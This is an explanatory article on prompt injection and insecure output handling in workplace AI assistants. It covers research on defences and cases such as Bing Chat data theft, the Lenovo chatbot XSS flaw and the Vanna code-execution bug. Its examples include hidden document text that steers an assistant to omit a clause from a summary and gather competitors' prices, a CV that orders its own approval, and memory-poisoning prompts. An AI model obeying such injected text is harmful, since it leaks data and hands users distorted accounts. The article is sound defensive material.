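# Prompt injection and insecure output handling: AI security threats that staff usage rules do not stop

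## What do workplace AI rules cover, and what do they leave out?

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in text that an artificial intelligence (AI) system will process, and the system acts on them though neither its developer nor its user intended it to. Insecure output handling is a weakness in the software around the AI, which runs, displays or forwards the AI's output without the checks it would apply to text from a stranger. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and the problem now concerns any organisation whose AI assistants can open mail, search files or send messages. Many organisations have responded to these assistants by writing rules for their staff. The rules deal with real risks, but an employee can follow all of them and still set off an attack.

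An employee in a purchasing department might receive revised terms from a supplier and ask the company's approved assistant to summarise them. The employee uses a work account, puts nothing confidential into a public tool, and checks the figures in the summary against the document before passing it on. The document's last page also contains a paragraph in white text on a white background, which a person will not see but the assistant processes with the rest. The hidden paragraph instructs the assistant to leave a new penalty clause out of the summary and to find out what the company pays the supplier's competitors. The employee's good conduct does not affect whether the assistant complies, which depends on the model and the design of the software around it.

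### What the rules contain

Organisations' written rules on how staff may use AI tools, or usage rules, tend to be short and similar. The *Policy on the use of generative AI* for government employees in British Columbia, Canada, has three rules. Employees may put confidential information into the tools that the province has licensed from Microsoft, but not into public ones such as ChatGPT. They must review outputs for accuracy and completeness. They must also edit the text so that it is respectful and fits the government's style guides.

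The Australian Government's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly*, issued in October 2025, has much the same core rules. Staff are to keep personal and security-classified information out of public tools, check outputs for accuracy, fairness and bias, and remain accountable for whatever they create or share. Other organisations start by limiting which tools staff can use. Defra, Britain's environment department, allows only those on a vetted list and cites compliance with government security standards as one reason.

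Australia's Department of Finance has more detailed staff guidance, with versions from March and April 2026. Under this guidance, staff take a training course before they use AI, verify what it produces and leave final decisions to people. They disclose its use when it significantly influences a decision, or when a reader could mistake the text for human work. According to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*, the tool an employee may use depends on how sensitive the data is. Sensitive and protected material may go only into the fully licensed version of Microsoft 365 Copilot, in a "work mode" that runs inside the department's own systems, and only for a registered purpose.

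The employee with the supplier's document has followed all of these rules. The list of approved tools determines which program opens the document, regardless of who wrote it. Data rules cover what the employee enters into the tool, but the white paragraph comes from outside. Disclosure rules apply only after the text has been produced. The duty to check outputs comes closest to helping, because a close reading of the whole document would have shown that the summary left out the penalty clause, but the summary was meant to save the employee that reading. Comparing the summary with the document would not have revealed the search for competitors' prices.

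The data rules may even make a successful attack more harmful. The Department of Finance's earlier staff document, *Guidance on the use of generative artificial intelligence (AI)*, described Copilot as a "closed" tool because it could reach only internal material such as SharePoint files, Teams chats and Outlook emails. But outsiders write much of the email in an Outlook mailbox. Moving confidential work into an internal assistant is a sensible protection against leaks to the companies that run public tools, but it also puts the confidential files within reach of a system that processes strangers' emails.

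Two studies suggest that these governments are not unusual. In *Local Differences, Global Lessons*, Kaffee, Atanasova and Rogers (2025) compared the published AI policies of ten European news organisations and ten European universities. All ten news organisations required human oversight, and nine of the ten universities had a warning or rule about private and sensitive data. The recurring warnings and rules ranged from copyright to environmental impact, but there was no category for instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads. The researchers tabulated only points that at least two organisations in the same sector had made, so an individual policy may have had such a rule.

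Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026), in *Chat First, Worry Later*, asked the employees instead. Their survey, from around the start of 2024, covered 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work. Of these, 121 had no employer rules on generative AI or knew of none. Among the other 103, the most common rules were these:

| Rule reported by employees | Number (of 103) |
|---|---|
| Anonymise the data entered | 47 |
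| Enter no personal information | 43 |
| Use only documents up to a set level of confidentiality | 41 |
| Limit the sharing or external use of outputs | 36 |
| Restrict use to certain departments or people | 33 |
| Complete training first | 12 |

Each rule in the survey concerns who may use the tool, what they put in, or what they do with the result. But respondents chose from a fixed list, so the survey would probably have missed any rule about incoming text, and employers have had nearly three years since then to write new rules.

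At least one government has since addressed the gap. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2026, warns about prompt injection and advises treating outside text "as data to analyze, not instructions to follow". An employee cannot carry out that advice by being careful, because it is the system that does or does not follow the text. In the guide's example, an AI system that scans documents could leak sensitive information if it followed instructions written in one of them. A designer or an administrator sets the protections, which are read-only access, a short list of permitted actions, external sharing switched off by default, and the removal of links and scripts from incoming content.

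Some governments address the security of AI systems separately from their guidance for staff. Canada's older *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence* has one list of good practices for everyone who uses a tool and another for institutions that deploy one. The list for institutions includes testing a system against deliberate attack. Australia has a companion document for agencies, *Managing access to public generative AI tools*, which makes them responsible for technical controls such as upload blockers. An organisation that borrows only the staff guidance will have no rules for the system itself.

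### From a question to an answer, or to an action

An assistant is built around a large language model (LLM), which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. The model only receives and returns text, so other software has to carry out actions such as opening a file or sending a message. All the text the model receives at one time is its context.

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to summarise the supplier's new terms and compare them with last year's. The assistant's software begins the context with instructions the developer wrote in advance, such as what the assistant is for and how it should answer, and then adds the employee's request. Next, it searches the company's files and the employee's mailbox and copies whatever looks relevant into the context, such as the new terms, last year's contract and perhaps some emails about it. This automatic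 fetching, called retrieval, lets a model answer from documents it was not trained on, but it often brings in material that the employee did not pick and may not have read.

The context now holds text from the developer, the employee and the supplier in a single sequence. The model continues that sequence token by token, and the software displays the result as a summary. Nothing inherent in this process separates instructions from information, so a sentence from the supplier can work like a request from the employee.

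An agent is an AI system that can call tools as well as write text. A tool is a function that other software makes available, such as searching a database, sending an email or running code. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a set format instead of an answer, giving the tool's name and the details to use. The surrounding software carries out the request, often with the employee's own permissions, and adds the result to the context for the model to use in its next step. A single question can lead to many such rounds. If the employee had asked an agent to compare the terms and arrange a call if prices had gone up, the agent might have added the call to two calendars.

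### The two threats

Security specialists call material like the supplier's document untrusted content, meaning any text or image in the context that someone outside the organisation could have written or altered. This includes incoming email, public web pages and most attachments. Content from a sender who seems honest is still untrusted, because an attacker may have tampered with a reputable company's document or taken over its mailbox.

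In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the system, as a member of the public might with a company's customer service chatbot. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in something the system will read later, without using the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, who directs platform research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example similar to the supplier's document. A recruitment system asks an LLM to score applicants' CVs, and one applicant has added hidden text that tells the model to approve the CV for interview. The model does so. The recruiter has used the system as intended and the applicant does not work for the company, so no staff rule applies to the mistake or the person who caused it.

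That applicant gained only a better score, but the loss can be much larger with an agent. David C advises designers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

Insecure output handling is insufficient checking and cleaning of a model's output before it goes to other systems, according to OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, and it now calls this weakness improper output handling. Without enough checking, a web browser may run a script that the model has written into its answer, or a server may execute the model's text as a command.

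One of OWASP's scenarios combines the two threats. A user asks an assistant to summarise a web page that contains an injected instruction to collect sensitive material from the user's conversation. The model encodes that material in its output, nothing checks the output, and the data go to a server the attacker controls. The attack in the supplier's document would work the same way. Prompt injection puts competitors' prices into the model's output, but they are still inside the company, perhaps visible only to the employee, who may already have access to them. The prices leak when another program acts on the output, for instance by contacting an outside address that the model has written into it. Checking the output before the program acts on it can stop the leak, even though the model has already followed the supplier's instructions.

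Each threat can also do harm alone. The recruiter's system did harm without a faulty program downstream, because it produced a wrong judgement that a person might then rely on. In another OWASP scenario, a user rather than an outside attacker asks a chat tool to delete every table in a database, and the software runs the resulting query without checking it. SC Media reported that both threats remain on OWASP's 2026 list of ten risks for LLM applications, with prompt injection still first.

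Usage rules do not stop prompt injection or insecure output handling, but they do cover some related problems, such as jailbreaking. In jailbreaking, a user tries to get a model past its safety restrictions, usually to obtain content that its maker has prohibited. This can overlap with direct prompt injection, since in both cases a person types something designed to override the system's instructions. An employer can forbid employees from doing this and discipline those who do.

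Pasting secrets into a public tool is also the employee's own act. Nirschl and colleagues cite Australian hospitals where staff had entered patient data into ChatGPT to write clinical reports, and where ChatGPT was then banned. A ban suits that case because staff chose to enter the data. In the supplier's case, the employee discloses nothing, and the data would leave through software the company had approved. The duty to check outputs is meant to counter overreliance, the habit of believing a model's answers too readily. OWASP explicitly separates overreliance from improper output handling, which concerns what programs do with the text before anyone has judged whether it is true.

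### What an attack needs from the employee

Usage rules work only by changing what people do, but some attacks require nothing from the victim beyond normal work. An employee might ask an assistant to summarize a supplier's document that contains malicious instructions, or ask about something else and have retrieval bring that document in. The assistant then follows the instructions. Security researchers call an attack "zero-click" when the victim doesn't have to make a mistake or take any special step, such as opening a message or following a link. A usage rule can't stop such an attack unless it bans the assistant.

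Other attacks require one click. The summary might contain a link with company data in its address, so that clicking it sends the data outside the company. Most staff have had some training about links in suspicious emails, but this link would appear in an answer from a tool their employer has told them to use.

The remaining attacks work only if the employee approves a proposed action. The Government of Canada's guide to agentic AI gives the example of a system that picks a meeting time and drafts the invitation, but sends it only after a person agrees. The guide recommends this step before an agent sends or publishes anything, spends money or changes a record, unless the likely impact is low and the action is easy to reverse. The rule that people make the final decisions does apply here, and the employee has a real opportunity to refuse, provided that the approval request shows what the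 agent is about to do and the employee notices what is wrong with it. At the guide's next level of autonomy, the system schedules the meeting itself and notifies the user, so an injected instruction can take effect without any approval beyond the employee's original request.

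## Why can a model be steered by text it was only asked to read?

The supplier's hidden paragraph can work like a request because it reaches the model in the same form as the employee's own words. Most software that accepts text from strangers has some mechanical way to separate that text from commands, but an LLM has only a trained tendency to prioritize some text over other text.

### Several sources, one sequence

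A model's context is a single sequence, with markers that show the role of each part. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the usual roles: the system (the developer's instructions), the user, the model's own reasoning, its answers, and tool output, which includes fetched pages and documents. The roles are meant to carry different authority. System text should take priority over the user's, and the model should use tool output as information without following instructions in it.

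The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates with those numbers. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) point out in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that this conversion does not depend on who wrote the token. The word "penalty" gets the same embedding in the employee's request as in the supplier's hidden paragraph. Instructions also have no vocabulary of their own. Pant and colleagues compared collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages and found that 62% to 82% of the tokens in the prompts also occurred in the messages, depending on how the model splits text.

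The model then works through a series of layers. In each one, the position from which the next token will come takes in a weighted sum of information from the earlier positions. Sorted by origin, the sum has two parts:

new information = sum over trusted tokens (weight × content) + sum over untrusted tokens (weight × content)

The attention weights depend on the tokens' content and position, and a standard model has no separate input for who provided them. A designer cannot just set the weights on untrusted text to zero, because the model could not then summarise the supplier's document.

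Role markers do not change this, because they are tokens too. If an outsider types a marker into a document and the software fails to remove it, the model receives a marker identical to a genuine one. Well-designed software removes these forgeries, but even genuine markers affect the model only to the extent that it was trained to respond to them. Developers train models on many examples in which the right answer follows the system text and ignores commands in tool output. This can give the model a strong tendency to do the same, but nothing in the model checks whether it did so in a particular answer.

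Ye and colleagues found that text that sounded like a user had much the same effect inside a model as the marker for a user. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then took 200 real conversations and wrapped the users' messages in the marker for tool output. In all four models they examined, the probe still classed the messages as user text, with an average probability of 76% to 88%, and gave tool output no more than 20%.

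Attacks also succeeded more often when this confusion was greater. In 1,000 simulated attempts to make an agent send a file to an outsider, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe scored the injected command as least like user text, and 70% of the time when it scored the command as most like user text. The four models were moderate in size, with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so larger models may distinguish the roles better.

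### Why the database fix does not carry over

Databases had a similar problem long before LLMs. Programs send commands to many databases in a language called SQL, and in an SQL injection attack, text from an outsider runs as part of such a command. A staff directory can show the fault without any attacker. The program takes a surname from a search box and puts it between quotation marks:

`SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE surname = 'Patel'`

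When someone searches for O'Brien, the same program produces this:

`SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'`

The database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark, so the surname becomes "O" and the remaining letters become part of the command. Those letters aren't valid SQL, so the search fails. An attacker would type valid SQL after the apostrophe.

A parameterised query avoids both the failed search and the attack. The program sends the command with a placeholder in it, and sends the surname separately:

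`SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE surname = ?`

`value: O'Brien`

The database works out what the command is from the first line alone. It then does nothing with the value except compare it with the surnames in the table. If someone types an entire SQL command into the search box, the database looks for a person with that text as a surname and finds nobody. David C stresses that this holds whatever the input is, so the protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

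In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, software developer Willison (2022) wished that language models had separate inputs for instructions and data, and treated the two differently. One version of GPT-3 already had two such fields, but injected instructions in the data field still worked. In April 2023, Willison added that this separation looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the LLM architecture of the time.

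If a developer writes a prompt with a placeholder, such as "Summarise this document: ?", the software fills the placeholder before the model runs, so the model receives the request and the document as a single sequence. There is no special character to make safe, like the apostrophe in a database query, because any ordinary sentence might work as an instruction. The database only compares "O'Brien" with other strings of letters, whereas a model has to interpret the supplier's document, and it does so by the same process that interprets the request.

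The recruitment system in David C's December 2025 article shows how fine the distinction between evidence and instructions can be. The CV is meant to affect the score, so a line about ten years of relevant experience should raise it, but a hidden line ordering the system to approve the candidate should not. A database would store both lines without acting on either, whereas the model has to use the first as evidence and disregard the second as an order. Because both lines came from the same applicant in the same file, even a perfect record of who wrote what would not be enough to tell them apart.

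### The confused deputy

David C thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous, because it suggests that a similar fix is coming. He prefers an older idea, the confused deputy, in which someone gets a more privileged program to act on their behalf. For example, a printing service might be able to open every file on a shared computer. A user who isn't allowed to open the payroll file asks the service to print it, and the service does, using its own access. The usual remedy is to make the service check the user's permissions.

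In the purchasing department, the assistant has the employee's access to files and email, and the supplier has none. The hidden paragraph gets the assistant to look up competitors' prices for the supplier. The model processes the employee's words and the supplier's words together, then writes the search request. Checking who asked does not help here, because the file system receives a valid request from the employee's account with no record of whose words led to it.

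David C therefore calls LLMs "inherently confusable". A programmer could fix the printing service by adding the missing check, but he argues that an LLM's confusion comes from the way the technology works, so organisations can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack.

### From the chat box to the document

In the first well-known cases, the attacker typed the instructions. In September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, given a text to translate, followed an instruction in the text instead, even when the developer's part of the prompt warned that the text might contain tricks. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" a day later, by analogy with SQL injection, though a Twitter user had already used the phrase that May. Four days after proposing the name, he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection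 and many other attacks but had no idea how to beat this one reliably.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and tested it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built with GPT-4. A demonstration page for the work, *Turning Bing Chat into a Data Pirate*, describes a website whose text got Bing Chat to seek the user's personal information and send it to an attacker. The user only had to chat with Bing Chat while the page was open in the browser, without asking about the website. That version of Bing Chat is no longer in use, but assistants still take in text the same way.

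Greshake and colleagues also listed places where an attacker can put instructions. Web pages can contain them in plain view or in text that visitors can't see, and hidden text worked on Bing Chat. Software that extracts words from a page or document often discards their colour, so the supplier's white text reaches the model like any other text. An attacker can also email the instructions, put them in a code library that programmers import, or place them in an image if the model accepts images. Metadata, such as a file's title or the written description attached to a picture, can also carry instructions if the software copies it into the context.

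Tool results are easy to overlook as a source of untrusted text, because the tool itself may be trustworthy. A company's own support system returns tickets that customers wrote, and its calendar returns invitations from outside. Ye and colleagues cite research in which attackers used an emailed invitation to locate a person, take data and turn on a boiler. A designer who marks whole systems as internal or external will miss the outside text that internal systems return.

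### Instructions that outlast the conversation

An injected instruction normally disappears with the context that contained it. But many assistants have a memory, a store of notes that the software keeps between conversations and copies into later contexts. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that an injection could persist by causing the assistant to save it in such a store.

In the purchasing case, the hidden paragraph might lead the assistant to save a note that the employee prefers this supplier. The note would remain even if the document were deleted. When the employee asks for a shortlist of suppliers weeks later, the software adds the note to the context without the document, and the note looks like something the employee once said.

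Some companies have tried this for marketing. Microsoft (2026), which sells both an AI assistant and security software, found hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. The button is a link that sends the assistant a prompt, part of which tells it to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count doesn't measure how many assistants stored the instruction.

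The buttons also expose a gap in any defence that relies on roles. The link puts the company's words into the user's turn, so a model that obeyed only users would still follow them. To close that gap, the software would have to track that the words came from a link.

### Is the flaw permanent?

David C thinks it is "very possible" that prompt injection will never be mitigated as fully as SQL injection, because detection, training and the marking of data are all attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection attacks, reports broad agreement among specialists that the problem is "not solvable, only containable".

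Pant and colleagues have tried to prove this for models that process trusted and untrusted text together, keep no unalterable record of where each piece came from, and use the result to decide whether to refuse a request or call a tool. The property they ask for sounds modest. If two versions of an untrusted text mean the same thing, they should lead to the same decision.

A model could try to secure this by working out the source of each piece of text from its internal representation. The lowest possible error rate for such a guess, when both sources are equally likely, is

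½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the representations of trusted and untrusted text are. It is 0 if they are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap. At the level of embeddings TV must be below 1, because both kinds of text use the same words. For deeper layers, Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap remains. The model must then fall back on what it learned in training. Training covers a finite number of wordings, while the same meaning can take an unlimited number, so good results in training cannot guarantee good results everywhere.

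This is a sound reason not to expect a guarantee from training alone. But the last step of the proof, that the property actually fails for some wording, does not follow, since a wording that nobody tested may still turn out fine. In the researchers' small experiment, two models refused all five attacks, although the injected text did change the length and phrasing of some answers.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) gives a narrower proof about filters that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. The proof assumes that the filter leaves every safe prompt unchanged and that a tiny change in the prompt never causes a jump in the filter's output. The prompts can be pictured as points on a map, with the safe ones in one region. The filter leaves safe points unchanged however close they lie to the region's border, so it must also leave at least one point on the border unchanged. Under an additional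 condition, some unsafe prompts beyond the border get through as well. The proof does not cover filters that can reject a prompt outright, which is an ordinary thing for a filter to do.

Neither proof rules out a different kind of model. Pant and colleagues say their result doesn't apply if the architecture gives each token a source label that no outsider can write or change. They count one existing design, ASIDE, as an early example.

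*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives every token two possible embeddings, one for instructions and one for data. The data version is the ordinary embedding rotated by 90 degrees, which means taking its numbers in pairs and turning each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). The surrounding software decides which version applies, so nothing written in a document can change that choice. The researchers tested this by putting an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data. A model scored high if it carried out the instruction only in the first case. Without any training on attacks, models using ASIDE scored 12 to 44 percentage points higher than comparable models that had markers and a written explanation of which parts were instructions and which were data.

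Attacks still worked, though less often. On one set of tests the average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, and on a harder one only from 45% to 36%. The tests covered single exchanges with fairly small models, of up to 13 billion parameters. An unforgeable label gives the model reliable information about a token's source, but training still determines how the model uses that information.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, tried to make the label count for more. Their software labels each token as coming from the operator, the model, the user or an untrusted source. The label then enters the calculation of the weights:

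score = usual match between two tokens + adjustment for their two sources

With a strongly negative adjustment, the model's answer draws almost nothing from untrusted tokens. Fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded in all the standard tests, on four models of up to 8 billion parameters. Two attacks designed with full knowledge of one model's internals succeeded 1.4% and 1.6% of the time, compared with about 50% without the defence. When the researchers switched off the adjustment in the finished models, attack success rates rose to between 8% and 98%, so most of the protection came from the adjustment.

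The drawback, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, is that the model loses the useful content along with the attack. They avoided this in their training examples, and in the test set built the same way, by labelling the document as permitted and only the injected sentence as untrusted. The purchasing assistant's software could not do that, because it could trace the whole document to the supplier but could not identify which paragraph was the attack. Labelling everything as untrusted would leave the model hardly able to summarise the terms, while labelling everything as permitted would let the hidden paragraph through.

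Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, tested whether existing models already contain the information they need to recognize an attack. They studied eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Hidden states are the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. The researchers trained probes on these numbers to detect whether the latest tool result contained an attack, then tested the probes on tasks, attacks and developer instructions not used in training. The probes scored 0.93 to 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means every attacked case ranked above every clean one. These scores are slightly inflated because, for each model, the researchers reported the score from the layer that did best on the test data.

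The models often obeyed the injected instructions anyway, which Dong and colleagues call a "knowledge–action gap". In some cases the danger never appeared in the model's written reasoning, and in others it appeared but the model still obeyed. When the researchers used the probe to trigger a short warning inserted into the reasoning, the attack success rate on difficult tests fell from 34.6% to 0% in one model and from 44% to 7% in another.

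A model can represent an injected command as a user's words, as Ye and colleagues found, and still carry a clear signal that something is wrong. Text that sounds like a user is unusual in the middle of a tool result, and a probe can learn to detect that pattern. Dong and colleagues found some evidence for this. In two of the eight models, the description that best matched the probe's output was of a tool result containing a directive about how to respond.

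So the strong form of the NCSC's argument, that there is no distinction inside an LLM to work with, looks overstated. Models do pick up statistical traces of an attack, and designers can add labels that outsiders cannot forge. But nobody in this research has produced the equivalent of the parameterised query, which lets a program use a stranger's text in full while guaranteeing that it cannot act as a command. A probe can miss an attack. Dong and colleagues tested theirs against attacks that another model had rewritten repeatedly, and it still caught nearly all of them. However, the rewriting selected for versions that fooled the agent, so the test did not show how well the probe catches attacks selected to evade it.

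Even a complete fix would take time to spread. Parameterised queries solve SQL injection, but many websites had still not protected themselves in the 2010s. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the organisations breached through SQL injection that decade.

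## How can a model's output harm the systems that receive it?

A model has no equivalent of the parameterised query, but most programs that receive its output are ordinary software, such as browsers and databases. Respan (2026), a company that sells AI testing tools, points out that a database can distinguish commands from values, and a browser can distinguish formatting codes from text, if the developer uses the available protections. Model output can harm these systems when the developer does not apply those protections to it.

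### Output is only as trustworthy as its worst input

Anyone who can influence what a model reads can influence what it writes, so other software should trust its output no more than the least trusted text in its context. Suppose the purchasing assistant answers from the developer's instructions, the employee's request, an internal price list and the supplier's new terms. The first three are reasonably safe, but the supplier's text may have affected any sentence in the answer, and nothing in the answer shows which ones. Other software should therefore handle the whole answer as if the supplier had written it.

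OWASP advises developers to "treat the model as any other user" and to check its responses before they reach other software. It compares passing on unchecked output to giving users indirect access to extra functions. For example, a member of the public with no direct access to a company's database may be able to reach it through a chatbot whose output goes there.

Every later step also has to treat the text with the same low trust. If the assistant saves its summary and another model uses it a month later, that model is still working from the supplier's words. By then the file may look like an internal document because it carries an employee's name and sits in a company folder.

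Developers who check what strangers type into web forms may not check a model's reply, because it arrives over a secure connection from a service the company pays for. The connection only verifies which service sent the text, not whose words influenced it.

The damage depends on what is connected to the model. *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024), from the software security company JFrog, distinguishes "isolated" prompt injection, where the model can only produce text for someone to read, from "integrated" prompt injection, where its output leads directly to commands or decisions. The table lists the usual connections and what developers do about each.

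| Receiving system | What can go wrong | Established fix |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The browser runs a script contained in the answer | Encode the output, or remove all but a few harmless formatting codes |
| Automatically loaded image or link preview | The address requested carries data to an outside server | Allow only listed addresses; set a content security policy |
| Database | Text alters a command, or the model writes a destructive one | Parameterised queries; a read-only account |
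| Shell or code interpreter | Text from the model runs with the application's own access | Do not execute it directly; use a sandbox |
| Web request made by a server | The server contacts an internal system that outsiders cannot reach | Allow only listed destinations |
| File path | The program opens or overwrites a file outside the intended folder | Work out the final location and check it, or let the model choose only from a list |
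| Terminal | Invisible control characters change what the screen shows | Remove the control characters or make them visible |
| Structured data or tool arguments | The program accepts a field, value or type of object it should refuse | Check against a schema and reject anything else |

These fixes also help when there is no attacker. A model that writes a database command for the surname O'Brien may mishandle the apostrophe, and a parameterised query prevents that error.

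### A customer review on a staff dashboard

A shop might use a model to condense each customer review into one line on a web page that its support staff keep open. One customer writes:

`The lamp is <b>far too bright</b> for a bedroom.`

The codes in angle brackets are tags in HTML, the language of web pages, and `<b>` starts bold text. The model keeps the tags in its summary. The dashboard's software then places the summary in a table cell exactly as it came:

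`<td>Customer finds the lamp <b>far too bright</b> for a bedroom.</td>`

The browser receives one page of HTML, with nothing to mark which tags came from the shop and which from the customer, so it shows three words in bold. The bold text is harmless, but a customer with no account on the shop's internal system has changed how one of its pages looks. If the customer had sent HTML that runs a script, the browser would have run that too. The script could have read whatever the dashboard displays and sent requests as the logged-in employee.

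This attack is called cross-site scripting, or XSS. According to OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet*, the name comes from early versions that mostly stole data from one website through another, but it now covers injecting almost any content into a page.

The fix is output encoding. Before the software puts the summary into the page, it replaces each character that has a special meaning in HTML with a code for displaying that character. The opening bracket becomes `&lt;` and the closing one `&gt;`:

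`<td>Customer finds the lamp &lt;b&gt;far too bright&lt;/b&gt; for a bedroom.</td>`

The employee now sees the brackets and the letter b on the screen, and nothing is bold. Any other tag would also appear as text, so the developer doesn't need a list of dangerous ones. As with the parameterised query, the protection does not depend on recognising an attack.

The encoding has to come after the model, because cleaning the review first would remove the customer's tags but not any that the model adds. The right encoding also depends on where the text is going, as OWASP notes, because different characters have special meanings in a web page and a database. An application needs to check both what goes into the model and what comes out. Respan notes that OWASP counts input checks as part of prompt injection and output checks as output handling.

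Even a careful developer may choose not to encode everything, because users expect a chat assistant's answers to have headings, lists and links, which the software produces by converting the model's text into HTML. The usual protection is then a sanitiser, a program that removes every tag from the finished HTML except those on a short list of harmless ones. Sanitising is harder to get right than encoding, since a mistake in the list can let a script through.

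### The Lenovo chatbot

Lenovo's customer support chatbot, Lena, had a flaw of this kind. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025) dates the disclosure to August 2025. Cybernews, whose researchers found the flaw, published the fullest account, *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025).

Lenovo's support chatbot, Lena, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and a customer could get it to write its answers in HTML. Lenovo's software saved those answers in the chat history without removing harmful code, so a browser that later opened the conversation would run that code. If the customer then asked for a human, a support agent opened the same history on a work computer, and the code ran there too.

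The researchers showed that this exposed the agent's session cookie, a piece of data that a browser sends to prove that its user has logged in. An attacker could use the cookie to enter the support system as that agent without a password. The researchers warned that the attacker could then have read active chats with other customers, and possibly past ones. They thought an attacker might also be able to run commands on Lenovo's systems, but they didn't test this.

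Lenovo acknowledged the flaw and told Cybernews that it had deployed a solution "without putting our customers at risk". It did not describe the solution in its statement. The researchers advised stripping code from chatbot responses, checking content before storing it, restricting what the browser may load and giving the chatbot's software as few permissions as possible.

The attacker in this case would have typed the instructions directly into a public chatbot, but the account at risk belonged to a support agent who had never used the chatbot. Opening transferred conversations is part of a support agent's job, so no usage rule could have prohibited it.

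### Images that load by themselves

A page can leak data without running a script. To display an image, a browser requests it from the address given in the page. That address can include extra text after the file name, and the server that receives the request can record the whole address. If injected instructions get the model to include an image whose address contains a competitor's prices, the prices leave the company as soon as the browser tries to display the answer, even if the image doesn't exist.

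Link previews can also leak data. Many messaging programs fetch a linked page to show its title and picture under the message. If an agent posts a link, the preview may send the address, and any data in it, to the linked site before anyone clicks.

One fix is for the application to check every address in the output against an allowlist, a list of permitted sites, and remove the rest before displaying the answer. A second is to set a content security policy, a line of settings that a web server sends along with a page to tell the browser where the page may load things from. A strict one for the staff dashboard might be:

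`Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self'; img-src 'self'`

`'self'` means the site the page came from. The browser will now refuse to load an image from any other site, so it never sends the request that would have carried the data. It will also refuse to run a script written into the page itself, so an attack like the Lenovo one could fail here even if the developer had forgotten the encoding.

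Such a policy is meant to be that second layer. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the current draft from the body that develops web standards, recommends it as "defense-in-depth" and warns that it is "not a replacement for careful input validation and output encoding". The browser can also report each item it blocks, which may be a security team's first sign that someone has injected content.

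How well a content security policy protects a page depends on which sites it permits. If the developer gives no rule for images, the browser uses the page's default rule, according to MDN's *CSP* reference for web developers. A rule that permits images from every site is convenient when pictures come from many places, but it still lets data leave through image requests. CentralCSP, which sells a service for monitoring these policies, advises permitting only the page's own site and the specific image hosts it uses. Data can also leave through a permitted site if that site fetches other addresses on request, a weakness that played a part in the Microsoft 365 Copilot case.

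The policy also does not apply when a messaging company's server fetches a preview, because the browser never makes that request. A rule about images does not stop an employee from clicking a link either. The application's allowlist can cover both cases, since it removes the address before the answer reaches anyone.

### Databases and generated code

When a model supplies only a value, such as a surname to look up, the parameterised query works as it always has.

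In many newer tools, an employee types a question such as "Which suppliers raised their prices this year?" and the model writes the whole SQL command. Separating the value from the command accomplishes little here because the command is no longer fixed. The protection has to come from the database account that runs the command. If the account is read-only, the database will reject a command to delete a table, whatever led the model to write it. Many databases can also restrict which rows an account may see, so that a regional manager's question can't return another region's figures. Without such restrictions, a read-only account would still let an attacker read everything in the database.

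Vanna, a programming library that turns questions into SQL, shows how a developer can guard one route and miss another. JFrog's researchers looked at it because they expected trouble with the SQL, but the serious flaw was in the charts. After running the query, Vanna asked the model to write a short program in the Python language to draw the results, and then ran that program directly. GitLab's *CVE-2024-5565* (2024), an entry in the software company's database of security flaws, records that the chart feature was on by default. (A CVE number is the public identifier of a known flaw.)

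Vanna had told the model to respond with only the code for a chart, but nothing enforced that instruction. The request for the chart included the user's question and the SQL that the model had just written from it, so the user's words could influence the code both directly and through the SQL. If an application passed strangers' questions to Vanna, a stranger could run any Python program on the server, with the same access to files and passwords as the application. A second researcher, Tong Liu, found the flaw independently.

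In response, Vanna's maintainer advised developers in the *Hardening Guide* to run the chart code in a sandbox if outside users can access the function. A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. Developers can also turn off the generated code, and Vanna will then draw a standard chart with fixed code. This is less flexible, but it removes the danger from this feature because no text from the model runs as a program.

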